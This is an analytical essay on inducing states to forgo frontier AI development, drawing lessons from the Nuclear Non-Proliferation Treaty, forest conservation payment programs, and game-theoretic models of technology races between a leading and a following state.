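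The most ambitious attempt to address this problem is *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), in which Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu study the years 1970 to 2000. They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, as a measure of its prior willingness to commit. They then matched members with non-members that were similar in this and other respects, treating each country in each year as a separate observation. CSIS reports that in the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it.

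A nearly sixfold difference is hard to dismiss, but matching can only control for what researchers can measure. Suppose two governments look alike from outside, but one has privately decided against the bomb while the other wants to keep the option of building it. If the first joins the treaty and the second doesn't, the comparison will attribute to the treaty a decision the first government had already made. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that their measure of preferences is imperfect. Their tests suggest that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the result, although a smaller one could still account for part of it.

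The 5.5-percentage-point reduction is also an average. If half of the matched countries would never have pursued a bomb anyway, the treaty must have lowered the yearly chance in the other half by about 11 points. A treaty can therefore be very effective on average even if most of its signatories would have held back without it, and a state offering inducements cannot use this study to identify which signatories the treaty restrained.

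Other statistical work is less favorable to the treaty. Of 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu listed, six associated the treaty with less proliferation, and seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship. If the treaty mainly attracted states that would have held back anyway, studies that did not correct for this should have exaggerated its effect, so it is a little surprising that more than half found no clear effect. One reason may be that so few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons. Because governments hide these programs, researchers disagree about when they began and ended, and CSIS notes that reclassifying a few events can change a study's conclusion.

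In its review, CSIS doubts that statistics can ever settle the question, because a clean test would require randomly assigning membership or rerunning history without the treaty. It calls this a "fundamentally unidentified question," a term from the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke. CSIS still judges that the treaty probably reduced proliferation, mainly because inspections made secret programs easier to discover and stop.

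Researchers who use case studies give the treaty less credit. Etel Solingen examined nine states in East Asia and the Middle East and found that most of those that stayed non-nuclear, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, had decided to do so before they ratified the treaty. Jacques Hymans attributes the treaty's apparent success to the fact that few leaders have wanted nuclear weapons. He argues that if the treaty had been holding many countries back, more of them would have built weapons before it was widely accepted. Potter replies that Solingen and Hymans together cover only 13 states, too few to rule out a modest effect elsewhere.

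Some members certainly wanted the bomb. Iraq, Libya, Iran, Syria and North Korea all pursued nuclear weapons secretly after joining. Inspectors missed much of Iraq's program before the 1991 war, when the country may have been less than a year from its first test. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test in 2006. Philipp Bleek's statistical work, which Potter also reviews, suggests that signing the treaty has no effect on whether a state starts a weapons program, but that members that start one are less likely to finish. If that is right, the promise itself did little, and most of the treaty's effect came from the inspections that accompanied it. A coalition that paid for AI restraint but economized on monitoring would then be neglecting the more useful part.

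Governments can learn something even from a treaty that only screens. Kaplow (2015) argues that several screening institutions together reveal what states want, which can affect how others deal with them. In *Signing Away the Bomb*, Kaplow (2022) calls the wider nonproliferation regime a surprising success. Refusal to join was certainly informative in the nuclear case. Of the four states that have never joined, India, Israel and Pakistan have the bomb, and South Sudan became independent only in 2011. Other governments learned less when a state did join, because Iraq and Libya also signed.

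An AI coalition could learn something similar by offering an agreement to minor states. If a government with no apparent prospect of reaching the frontier refused terms that required it to give up almost nothing, other states would have reason to look more closely. The test works best when the inducement is small, because a large payment would also attract governments that meant to take the money and cheat, and the coalition would learn less from a signature.

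### Members with little to inspect

More than half of the treaty's non-nuclear members have so little nuclear material that they qualify for reduced inspections under a small quantities protocol, an addition to their agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA (2025) listed 99 states with such protocols as of June 30, 2025, 86 of them on a revised text and 13 apparently still on the original.

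These countries are the closest nuclear equivalent to minor states in AI, although the match is imperfect. A country with a protocol has little nuclear material now, but it might be able to acquire more, and its government might want to. Still, the treaty seems unlikely to have prevented many bombs in this group.

Reduced inspections save money, and the previous section's calculations suggest that a buyer should spend as little as possible on states that pose no risk. But the original small quantities protocol went too far. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022) explain in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* that the 1974 text suspended most reporting and all inspections. A state did not have to submit an initial report of its nuclear material, so the IAEA could not verify that it qualified for the exemption.

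In 2005, the IAEA's board agreed that the protocols were a weakness in the safeguards system and changed the standard text (IAEA, *Board Moves to Strengthen Nuclear Safeguards System*, 2005). Some states kept the original text. In 2024, the IAEA could not reach a conclusion about 15 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and all 15 had protocols based on that text.

An AI agreement would probably need a similar category, since full inspections in 180 minor states would be wasteful. It would also face a similar difficulty, because a government could quietly acquire chips while keeping its exemption. It could do so within months, much faster than it could build a nuclear industry. The cheapest safeguard might be to require every member to report its large clusters, let inspectors visit on request, and compare the reports with chip makers' sales records. This would cost little in a country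 with nothing to hide, and would give some warning if the country stopped being a minor state.

### Whether nuclear technology was a payment

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is evidence about inducements only if its members received one. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* describes the treaty as an exchange in which the nuclear powers offered civilian technology and a promise to work toward disarmament. Argentina criticized the treaty at the time as "the disarmament of the disarmed."

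Scholars disagree about whether access to nuclear technology was an inducement to join the treaty. Dane Swango argues that it wasn't, and Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that it was. One reason for doubt is that Article IV describes peaceful nuclear energy as an inalienable right, and states don't usually have to make concessions for what they already have a right to. Supplier countries had also been exporting nuclear technology for years before the treaty. India received a research reactor from Canada in that period, never joined the treaty, and used the reactor's plutonium in its 1974 nuclear test. A benefit is an inducement only if a state would lose it by refusing, and for a long time a state could refuse the treaty and still import reactors.

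The case for calling civilian nuclear help an inducement is stronger where the supplier made it conditional on a particular government's conduct, which Article IV alone did not do. The United States threatened to stop supplying reactor fuel to South Korea in order to change a decision about a plutonium plant. Potter reports that leaders in Kazakhstan, which inherited Soviet nuclear weapons, were receptive to the American argument that their civilian nuclear program depended on giving the weapons up. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* lists benefits contingent on a treaty as one of five explanations in the literature, alongside national security, international pressure, norms and domestic politics. That seems about right, since different states joined for different reasons.

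One advantage of nuclear technology as an inducement is that its value rises with the recipient's ability to use it. A country with no reactor could use help with medical isotopes but had little use for fuel technology, while an industrial country could build a power sector on what it imported. A uniform offer of technology was therefore worth more to the states whose restraint mattered more, which would not have been true of equal cash payments.

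Two studies from 2009 suggest that nuclear assistance may have increased the risk it was supposed to lower. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* linked civilian nuclear cooperation to a greater likelihood that the recipient would seek nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* linked the most sensitive kinds of assistance to a greater likelihood of acquiring them. According to Potter's summary of their work, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that treaty members were only slightly less likely to pursue weapons, and that the treaty spread technology that offset its restraining effect.

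The selection problem could distort these findings too. A government that secretly wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for reactors, so some recipients might have started weapons programs without any help. But the help could plausibly contribute to weapons programs, because working with reactors and nuclear fuel gives a country people and facilities it could use in one.

The earlier example, with a $500 billion prize and a $20 billion cost of trying, shows how badly this could go in AI. A minor state with a 3 percent chance of reaching the frontier would not try, since its expected prize is only $15 billion, and its promise would cost the buyer nothing beyond the fixed costs. If the buyer rewards it with enough computing power to raise its chance to 5 percent, its expected prize rises to $25 billion and trying becomes worthwhile. The state would then want $5 billion to keep a promise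 that it had been willing to make for free.

Suppliers could avoid most of this by offering only finished AI services, or computing capacity that stays in their own data centers. But capable states, whose restraint matters most, would gain the least from these safer benefits.

### What carries over to AI

Several countries that could probably have built nuclear weapons joined the treaty, including Canada, Japan and Sweden, and, after the Cold War, Argentina and Brazil. South Africa had built weapons and dismantled them before it joined. An offer open to everyone can therefore attract capable states, so the selection problem need not limit a treaty to members whose restraint matters little.

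But the treaty's common terms probably didn't persuade most of these states. Solingen emphasizes ruling coalitions that wanted trade and foreign investment, and other researchers emphasize alliances or domestic politics. Governments often decided to hold back for their own reasons and then used the treaty to make the decision official. An AI coalition that copied Article IV and waited for capable states to sign might be copying the least important part of the arrangement.

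Capable states may find AI restraint harder to accept than nuclear restraint. A country that gave up nuclear weapons could keep its reactors, because the treaty banned the weapons but allowed civilian nuclear power. With frontier AI, the most commercially valuable systems may also be the most dangerous, so a government that accepted restraint would give up part of a growing industry as well as any military advantage it hoped for. Sweden's decision to forgo nuclear weapons is therefore weak evidence that France or the United Arab Emirates would forgo frontier AI on similar terms.

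Researchers can study the nuclear treaty only after the fact, but those planning to offer inducements for AI restraint can still prepare to measure the effects. Before announcing an offer, they could record each state's data centers, research budgets and plans for new models. They could also make the offer to some states a year or two before others and compare the results, which would come closer to the experiment that CSIS considers impossible for the nuclear treaty. This would work better for testing inspection and reporting rules than for measuring restraint, because minor states have no frontier projects to give up, and a dozen plausible entrants are too few and too different from one another for a convincing comparison.

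## What forest payments show about paying for restraint that costs nothing

Researchers can run experiments with forests that they can't run with treaties. Conservation programs pay thousands of landowners to leave trees standing, satellites record which trees disappear anyway, and an organization can offer contracts in some villages and withhold them in others. *Redesigning payments for ecosystem services to increase cost-effectiveness* (Izquierdo-Tort, Jayachandran and Saavedra, 2024) cites a count of 550 active programs of this general kind, with about $40 billion in transactions a year. Many of them buy restraint, as an inducement for AI restraint would.

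These programs try to buy additionality, the difference between what a recipient does when paid and what they would have done unpaid. If a landowner planned to clear ten hectares and the payment stops her, the program has saved ten hectares. If her neighbor never planned to clear anything, paying him saves nothing, although both forests look the same at the end of the year.

The neighbor is also more eager to sign, because he gives up nothing for the money. Economists call this adverse selection, and it is the same problem as in the nuclear treaty. In *Optimizing Voluntary Deforestation Policy in the Face of Adverse Selection*, Van Benthem and Kerr (2010) say it arises because landowners choose whether to join and know better than the buyer what they would otherwise do with the land.

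### Land that nobody meant to clear

Costa Rica has one of the oldest national forest payment programs. A 1996 law banned the clearing of mature forest and also created payments for protecting it, so some owners could collect money for obeying the law. At first, the program accepted applicants in the order they applied. *Payment for Ecosystem Services in Costa Rica* (Ordóñez, Murguia and colleagues, 2023) reports that these early contracts tended to go to properties that would have lost little forest anyway, and that studies of them found small effects.

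Ordóñez and colleagues studied newer contracts by comparing 774 owners who enrolled between 2016 and 2019 with about 1,850 who had applied and qualified but never enrolled. According to administrators, the reason was often something like a missing document. Enrollment cut the rate of clearing by 81 to 87 percent, depending on the statistical method. But these properties had been losing only 0.152 percent of their area a year, so the reduction was about 0.09 hectares per property. The average participant had put forward 32 hectares for protection, so the program was paying for several hundred hectares for each one it saved in a given year.

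Both numbers are correct, and a coalition buying AI restraint could report its results either way. A payment that cut the overall chance of a state building frontier AI from 0.1 percent to 0.013 percent would also achieve an 87 percent reduction, but it would remove less than a tenth of a percentage point of risk.

The best evidence that cheap sellers are poor value comes from American farmland. The US Conservation Reserve Program pays farmers, chosen by auction, $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion a year to take cropland out of production for ten years. Aspelund and Russo (2024), in *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets*, compared farmers who barely won with farmers who barely lost. Three out of four marginal winners would have left the land uncropped without a contract. Among the losers, who received no payment, those who had asked for more money were more likely to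 keep growing crops, so a low bid was a sign that the government would be paying for something the farmer would do anyway.

Even so, Aspelund and Russo estimate that each auction leaves society $126 million better off than having no program, which is 15 percent of the gain from an ideal choice of farmers. A program can still be worthwhile when adverse selection wastes most of its potential, provided that some of the people who accept change what they do.

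In the Brazilian Cerrado, a savanna where soybean farming is expanding quickly, there may be few landowners who would otherwise clear their native vegetation but would keep it for an affordable payment. Gasparinetti, Wunder and colleagues (2026), in *Adverse selection and severe design constraints in PES*, asked 81 soybean producers to choose among hypothetical contracts for keeping native vegetation that they could legally clear. Producers who were likely to clear it wanted high payments, while many of those who would accept low payments had no strong reason to clear. Gasparinetti and colleagues warn of an "illusion of cost-effectiveness" in programs that enroll only the cheapest owners. The producers also wanted far more money for permanent protection, often more than the land was likely to earn them. A government might react similarly if a coalition asked it to give up frontier AI forever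 rather than for five years.

These were survey answers, and producers who expect a real program have a reason to name a high price. IPAM's *CONSERV* (2026) reports that a four-year pilot that paid Brazilian landowners for surplus native vegetation was effective, but IPAM, an environmental research institute, designed and ran the pilot.

### Choosing which land to promise

A landowner who intends to clear some forest can still be paid for restraint that costs her nothing if she enrolls only the part she means to keep. Mexico's national program allows this. Izquierdo-Tort and colleagues give the example of an owner with 20 hectares who wants to clear four. She enrolls the other 16, clears the four, and collects the payment without changing her plans.

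To test a stricter contract, the researchers recruited 64 landowners in the state of Chiapas whom the national program had turned down for lack of funds. They randomly offered 33 the usual terms, about $50 per hectare for a year, and the other 31 the same rate if they enrolled all their forest. On average, the owners had left 49 percent of their forest out of their original applications. Under the usual contract, owners cleared 1.9 percent of the forest they had chosen to enroll and 28.8 percent of the rest.

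The stricter contract reduced total clearing by 41 percent, even though fewer owners complied with it (71 percent, compared with 91 percent under the usual terms). Using an earlier estimate of what the usual contract achieves, Izquierdo-Tort and colleagues calculate that the cost of saving a hectare fell from $2,143 to $448. The experiment was small and lasted only a year, and most of the gain came from owners with a lot of forest. The researchers caution that a national program would struggle to map every holding and withhold the whole payment from violators, as was done in the experiment.

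An AI agreement could contain a similar loophole. It could restrain everyone on a state's territory but still let the state send money and engineers to a project abroad. A coalition that wanted the equivalent of full enrollment would need to cover that support too, and should expect some states to refuse the stricter terms.

### Why the wrong owners do not always enroll

Adverse selection is a tendency that other influences on who signs up can outweigh. *Self-selection into payments for ecosystem services programs* (Jack and Jayachandran, 2019) draws mainly on a two-year experiment in western Uganda, where a conservation group offered forest owners $28 per hectare in 60 of 121 villages. About a third of eligible owners enrolled. In the villages without the offer, about a third of owners had no net tree loss, so the program could have enrolled only owners who would have kept their trees anyway.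 But tree loss was 4.2 percent in the villages with the offer and 9.1 percent in the others. Without the payments, the owners who enrolled would apparently have cleared about as much as everyone else.

Enrollment didn't depend on owners' plans for their forest, because other things kept people out. Some owners hadn't heard of the program, some found the contract too complicated, and some feared the program was a trick to take their land. Owners who had signed a contract before were ten percentage points more likely to enroll, and they also tended to clear more forest, perhaps because their earlier contracts had been with timber dealers. The paperwork therefore happened to discourage some of the owners the program had least reason to pay, since they would have cleared less forest anyway.

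Jack and Jayachandran use a numerical example to show when such obstacles help. Ten landowners would accept a payment of 5 if signing up were effortless, and half of them would have kept their forest anyway. Signing up then becomes a burden, worth 4.5 on average:

- If the burden has nothing to do with an owner's plans, six enroll and only one of them changes what he does.
- If it is heavier for owners who meant to clear, five enroll and none of them changes anything.
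- If it is heavier for owners who meant to keep their forest, nine enroll and five of them change.

AI restraint probably resembles the second case more than the third. Inspections and research limits are a nuisance for a state with large data centers but hardly affect one without any. Some burdens are heavier for small states, though. A small foreign ministry may lack the lawyers to study a complicated agreement, and it might ignore one that offered little. A coalition could use such a burden as a filter, for example by requiring every paid member to set up its own office of AI inspectors first. But a payment of several billion dollars would easily cover the cost of hiring the inspectors.

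Interviews reported in *Do Payments Pay Off?* suggest that Costa Rican landowners enrolled partly to secure their property rights and contribute to conservation, not just for the money. Governments could likewise join an AI agreement for recognition or influence, so payments alone would not determine which ones join.

### One price for every state

The earlier example had three types of state, with odds of reaching the frontier of 0.1, 5 and 30 percent and reservation prices of zero, $5 billion and $130 billion. Suppose there are 100 states of the weakest type and one of each of the others. The weakest states would not try to reach the frontier even without an offer, because the attempt would cost more than its expected gain, so their promises remove no risk. A buyer who can't tell the states apart, or who feels obliged to treat them equally, must make them all the same offer. The table ignores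 the buyer's fixed costs and adds up the risk removed from each state.

| Offer | States that accept | Total cost | Risk removed | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn to every state | 100 minor states and the 5% state | $505bn | 5 points | $101bn |
| $130bn to every state | All 102 | $13,260bn | 35 points | About $379bn |
| $130bn to the two plausible entrants, nothing to the rest | All 102 | $260bn | 35 points | About $7.4bn |
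| Its reservation price to each state | All 102 | $135bn | 35 points | About $3.9bn |

With the $5 billion offer, 99 percent of the money goes to states that would have done the same without it. Raising the offer to $130 billion brings in the strongest state, but every other state gets the raise too, so each of the 30 extra points costs about $425 billion. If success would do $1 trillion of harm, as assumed earlier, removing a point of risk is worth $10 billion, and neither uniform offer is close to worthwhile.

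A token payment that attracted only the 100 minor states would look like a bargain but remove no risk. Gasparinetti and colleagues describe the same illusion in payments to farmers.

A buyer can avoid most of this waste without knowing each state's odds exactly. In the third row of the table, the buyer recognizes the two plausible entrants but can't tell which is stronger, so it pays both the higher price. It overpays the weaker one by $125 billion, and the deal is still worth making at $10 billion per point. If the buyer also couldn't tell the entrants from the 100 minor states, it would pay another $13 trillion.

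### Paying by estimated risk

The most direct remedy is to estimate each state's odds of reaching the frontier and pay accordingly. Alix-Garcia, Sims and Phaneuf, in *Using referenda to improve targeting and decrease costs of conditional cash transfers*, tested this idea on Mexico's forest program. They asked 862 community leaders whether they would vote to join at a randomly chosen payment, and used the answers to simulate three ways of selecting communities. Selecting those that would accept the least money was "inexpensive but ineffective." Selecting those most likely to lose forest would have provided more protection but cost more. Selecting by the ratio of risk to price gave a better balance, enrolling riskier land at a lower cost.

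The risk of clearing is hard to estimate. Ordóñez and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on terrain, weather, crops and distance to cities to predict which tenth of Costa Rican properties would be cleared fastest over the next two years. In two test years, the model identified 46 and 36 percent of these high-risk properties, and only 26 percent of the properties it flagged were actually high-risk.

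A forecast this poor can still be useful. The flagged properties later lost forest at three to four times the rate of the others. Ordóñez and colleagues estimate that enrolling only flagged properties would lower the cost of preventing a ton of carbon dioxide emissions from $71 to $41, although the effect they measured in this smaller group was not statistically significant.

If a coalition's forecasts were right as rarely, it would pay $5 billion each to about four states for every one that had 5 percent odds. It would spend roughly $4 billion per percentage point, compared with $101 billion under the uniform offer. The larger problem is that such forecasts would miss more than half of the risky states.

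Van Benthem and Kerr distinguish the same two errors in a model where rich countries pay poorer ones to protect forests. If the buyer wrongly expects a landowner to keep the forest, it makes no worthwhile offer and the landowner clears the land. If the buyer wrongly expects a landowner to clear the land, it pays for forest that would have been kept anyway. As the buyer's estimates get worse, the amount of forest saved falls toward half of what perfect information would allow.

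For AI, failing to pay a risky state is usually a worse mistake than paying a harmless one. Restraint by the state with 5 percent odds prevents $50 billion of expected harm for $5 billion, so a coalition could also pay nine harmless states $5 billion each and still break even. It should therefore lean toward paying when it is unsure whether a state is a plausible entrant.

Paying states according to risk will strike many governments as unfair, because it rewards the states closest to creating a danger and gives nothing to those that never came close. Jayachandran (2022) argues in *The Inherent Trade-Off Between the Environmental and Anti-Poverty Goals* that, in forest programs, conserving the most forest conflicts with helping the poor. Jayachandran divides each payment into compensation for changing behavior and a "pure transfer" on top. A buyer interested only in forest would eliminate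 the pure transfer, leaving a poor family no better off for joining. In the Mexican simulations, selecting by risk happened to favor poorer communities. Among states, it would favor richer ones, since most plausible entrants are rich.

A compromise is to sort recipients into a few broad brackets. Innovations for Poverty Action's *From Local Lessons to Global Scale* (2025), which draws on more than 40 studies, recommends this over a single national rate. It also concludes that payments work best on land under moderate threat, because paying for safe land protects little extra forest and the most profitable land costs too much. Similarly, the state with 5 percent odds was the best value in the three-state example. Ecuador put equity and simplicity ahead of matching payments to what owners gave up. Its program spread quickly across the country, but the results for additionality were mixed.

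For AI, the brackets could depend on how much computing power a state has. This would be easy to explain and check, but it would place a state with few chips and excellent researchers in too low a bracket. It would also give states a reason to buy enough chips to reach the next bracket.

### Menus and auctions

A buyer can also get sellers to reveal what they know. *Asymmetric information and contract design for payments for environmental services* lists two ways to do this: holding an auction, and offering a menu of contracts designed so that different sellers choose different ones.

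Van Benthem and Kerr mention, but don't pursue, a kind of menu in which a landowner pays a lump sum to join and then receives a payment for each unit of forest. Only someone who expects to supply enough units to recover the fee will pay it. An AI coalition could offer every state a choice between free membership with no payment and a second contract. Under the second, a state would pay a $1 billion fee and receive $60,000 for each H100 chip it moved into a monitored facility, where it could still use the chip for permitted work. A state with 100,000 chips would gain $5 billion from the second contract. One with 2,000 would lose $880 million, so it would choose free membership. Because every state would get the same offer, the coalition wouldn't have to declare any government unimportant.

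The menu works only if minor states can't cheaply imitate strong ones. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a minor state could buy 100,000 of them for about $3 billion and make a profit. The coalition would therefore have to count only chips that a state had before the announcement. It would also have to decide whether an American company's data center in the Emirates counts as Emirati. Like the brackets, a menu based on chips would undervalue a state whose strength lay in its engineers.

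An auction would probably do worse. In the American farmland program, the low bidders tended to be farmers who would have conserved anyway, and among states the lowest bids would come from the 100 with nothing to give up. Aspelund and Russo show that the government could close 41 percent of the gap between the present auction and an ideal one if it ranked farmers by the change it expected from each as well as by price. But a coalition that could score states this well would have little need for an auction. The two plausible entrants would also have little reason to underbid each other when the coalition needs restraint from both.

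### Obligations that burden only serious builders

Like the nuclear treaty, an AI agreement could set the same terms for every state, even if they restrict some more than others. A limit on large training runs would change nothing in Saint Lucia but might change a lot in France. Common terms avoid insulting states by ranking them, and nobody has to estimate how likely each state is to start building AI, since the rules automatically apply to any state that does.

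Requirements to open large clusters to inspectors or cancel training projects make selection worse when used alone. They raise the payment needed to recruit the states that matter, while minor states can still join without giving anything up, as in Jack and Jayachandran's example where nobody who enrolls changes anything. A coalition would have to compensate states for the burden. It could do so on equal terms by offering every member the same rate for each large cluster opened to inspectors or training project canceled, though most members would have nothing to claim.

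Paying for canceled projects would direct most of the money to states that changed their plans because of the agreement. But such projects are easy to invent. A government could announce an ambitious national model, cancel it and claim payment from the coalition. Inspectors would have to judge whether the project had been serious, and a state that had quietly decided against building a year earlier would get nothing.

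### Free membership and separate deals

The cheapest arrangement in the table, at $135 billion in total, is to let any state join without being paid and negotiate separately with the two plausible entrants. It resembles the solution in Verdier's model of the nuclear treaty, except that the most demanding state also gets an offer. Minor states join for free in the example because they lose nothing by signing, but in reality some would want at least the cost of hosting inspectors.

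The minor states might also object to being left out. A government that would have signed for nothing may refuse once it learns that another has received $130 billion for the same promise. The example gives a rough idea of how much a coalition could spend on avoiding such objections. At $10 billion per point, removing 35 points of risk is worth $350 billion. After paying the two entrants, the coalition would have $215 billion left, so it could give each of the 100 minor states up to $2.15 billion before the agreement cost more than it was worth. A coalition should judge these payments by the goodwill they buy, since they would not buy restraint.

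Separate deals also depend on what the buyer knows about each entrant. The state with 5 percent odds would insist that its odds were 30 percent, and in private talks the buyer would have no rival bids or published formula to check that claim against. Secrecy might spare some governments embarrassment, but it would also stop outsiders from checking whether the price was reasonable.

### Where states differ from landowners

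Landowners usually take or leave the price they are offered, but states can negotiate. Mexican communities vote on whether to apply, but the government sets the payment rates, and a community that refuses loses its place to another. In the example, restraint by the state with 30 percent odds prevents $300 billion of expected harm, so that state could hold out for far more than its reservation price of $130 billion. Minor states have little bargaining power individually, but a hundred of them could agree to stay out until the coalition paid them all. The uniform offer could then result from their bargaining rather than from the buyer's ignorance.

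Forest buyers also have satellite records of how much forest each property lost in previous years, and the Costa Rican model was trained on thousands of these histories. Few states have tried to reach the AI frontier, so nobody can train a similar model on past attempts. Estimates of a state's chances of getting there will depend on judgment for a long time.

In another respect, states are easier to sort than farms. Two neighboring farms can look identical from above although only one owner intends to clear forest, and a program with thousands of applicants can't investigate them all. There are fewer than 200 states, and public information makes it plain that most, such as Saint Lucia, are not plausible entrants. A coalition could therefore avoid the most expensive error in the table, paying 100 minor states as if they might build, if its members were willing to treat states differently.

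## When a technology leader will pay a follower to stop

Even a coalition that sorted states correctly might not keep paying them. In the examples so far, we assumed that buyers would spend up to the value of the harm they avoided for as long as the agreement lasted. But the most likely buyers are the governments leading the race, and a payment that serves a leader this year may be pointless to it in five years. The state being paid can foresee that the payments may stop.

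*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states developing AI to find when the leader would share technology with the follower in return for the follower giving up the race. The leader doesn't stop, so the deal resembles the nuclear treaty more than the mutual halt that Scher and colleagues propose.

### A race between two states

Each state has a stock of AI knowledge, which the model counts in whole units, and the leader starts at least one unit ahead. The race proceeds in rounds:

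1. Each state decides whether to do research. A round of research costs 1, and every other amount in the model is a multiple of that cost.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery, which adds one unit to its knowledge. It may also cause an accident, which harms both states.
3. Any discovery that goes beyond what either state knew before may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows in advance how far away it is.
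4. If the race continues, the state with more knowledge can share some of it.

Each unit of knowledge brings a benefit in every round. The states split the benefit if both have the unit, and the leader gets all of it if only the leader has it. The first state to reach transformative AI also collects a prize in every later round, and the other suffers a loss. Shared technology causes no accidents, because the leader has already tested it.

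Under the deal, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one unit of older knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, it ends for good and both act as they would have without it. The follower trades its chance of winning for free technology. The leader gives up its monopoly on some older knowledge, but it is certain to win and there are fewer accidents.

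### Too close or too far behind

Stafford and Trager find that a follower is easier to stop the further behind it is, but only if ordinary AI knowledge isn't worth too much. They call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. A follower with no hope of winning may still continue its research because it wants AI for its economy and its army.

In their main example, research produces a discovery in 40 percent of rounds, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being transformative AI. One state's research causes accidents that cost each state 0.25 per round on average. Both states value a payoff 5 percent less if it comes one round later. With these inputs, what happens to a hopeless follower depends on the value of a unit of knowledge:

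- If a unit is worth less than about 0.33 per round, the follower's half of the benefit doesn't cover the cost of research and accidents. It stops without a deal.
- If a unit is worth between 0.33 and 0.5, the follower would continue unless the leader shared technology, and the leader does share. By withholding a unit the leader would keep the other half of its benefit, but this is less than the 0.25 per round it would lose to the follower's accidents.
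- If a unit is worth more than 0.5, withholding it earns the leader more than the accidents cost. The leader won't share, and both states do research until one wins.

Stafford and Trager set the value at 0.9, so distance alone can't end the race. A follower that raced to the finish would win about 35 percent of the time from one unit behind, 24 percent from two and 17 percent from three. The table, calculated from the same inputs, shows how much better off each state would be with the deal than with a race. The leader's figures apply just after a discovery, when the leader has to decide whether to share. A state that loses the race is worse off by 4 per round in the high-stakes case and by 1 in the low-stakes case.

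| Gap | Follower, high stakes | Leader, high stakes | Follower, low stakes | Leader, low stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | −4.1 | +3.1 | +2.5 | −1.2 |
| 2 units | +2.2 | +0.8 | +5.9 | −1.6 |
| 3 units | +5.8 | −0.5 | +7.8 | −1.8 |

When the stakes are high, a follower one unit behind the leader refuses to stop in exchange for free technology, because it values its chance of winning more. If the follower is two units behind, both states accept the deal. If it is three or more units behind, the leader refuses, since it would probably win anyway and prefers to keep its knowledge to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

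If defeat is made less damaging, the two sides no longer reach a deal. The follower would accept one at any distance, but the leader refuses at every distance because it also has less to fear from losing. Clare and colleagues suggested that sharing benefits would make losing seem less damaging. If it did, followers would be easier to satisfy, but leaders would be less willing to satisfy them.

As in the earlier formula, the weaker states in the table ask for less, but the leader also offers them less. A deal requires a payment that both sides would accept, and in this example the range of such payments is one unit wide.

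Other inputs make it wider, and if ordinary knowledge is valuable enough, there is no overlap. No one can say how many units France is behind, either. Stafford and Trager suggest that a real agreement could require the leader to hand over all its research up to a certain date, or to disclose particular milestones on a schedule. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) objects to treating shared knowledge as an amount, because knowledge consists of evidence and a framework for interpreting it. A leader could keep to its schedule and still deliver documents that the recipient lacked the experience to use.

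### Whether a distant follower really stops

The Hopeless Laggard effect also depends on research being expensive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) omits this expense. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or pause, neither pays the other, and a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

Suppose the winner gets everything, both sides are moderately uncertain about the technology, and the leader would win 73 percent of the time if both made the same choice. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues imply that the leader will pause, even if the laggard races, when the harm from a catastrophe would be at least 0.7 times the value of winning. The laggard will join the pause only if the harm would be about 1.6 times that value. Between these two thresholds, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

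As the laggard falls further behind, its threshold rises to as much as 2.5, the opposite of the Hopeless Laggard effect. When racing is free, even a tiny chance of overtaking a paused leader is worth taking. Frontier AI costs billions of dollars, so most minor states would stay out, as Stafford and Trager expect. But as racing gets cheaper, states far behind become less likely to stop on their own.

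People don't always give up calmly when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played a simplified AI race. Their unsafe choices depended on whether they were ahead or behind, and most of all on what the opponent had just done. These findings are exploratory, as the data supported neither preregistered hypothesis, and a cabinet may behave differently from a volunteer. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a government would drop out as soon as the expected payoffs favoured it.

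A government also has to know that it is far behind. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines races between states that may be unsure of each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state that learns it is far behind may concede the race, which lowers the risk for everyone. A state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety.

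### Cash and technology

Stafford and Trager also consider a leader that pays in cash. The follower then neither does research nor receives any, so the gap grows with each of the leader's discoveries. A follower that began two units behind would be seven behind after five discoveries, and its chance of winning a renewed race would have fallen from 24 percent to about 4 percent. Anyone worried about a race would see the wider gap as an advantage, but the follower would see it as a disadvantage, because the leader pays it only as long as it might win.

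Suppose the follower would drop out of any race once it was five units behind. When the gap reaches five, the leader can stop paying without consequences. At four units, the follower expects the payments to end with the leader's next discovery, which takes two and a half rounds on average if the leader makes discoveries in 40 percent of rounds. If those few payments are worth less to the follower than its remaining chance of winning, it goes back to racing at four. The leader expects this and sees no point in paying at three. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, back to the first round, so the two states never sign an agreement.

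Cash can work if progress is slow. If discoveries came in only 2 percent of rounds, payments of four units would last 50 rounds on average, which might be enough for the follower. Stafford and Trager find some cases where both kinds of deal hold and others where only cash does. A technology deal works and a cash deal fails mainly when ordinary discoveries are frequent but transformative AI is a long way off. AI discoveries are frequent now, but people disagree about how far off transformative AI is.

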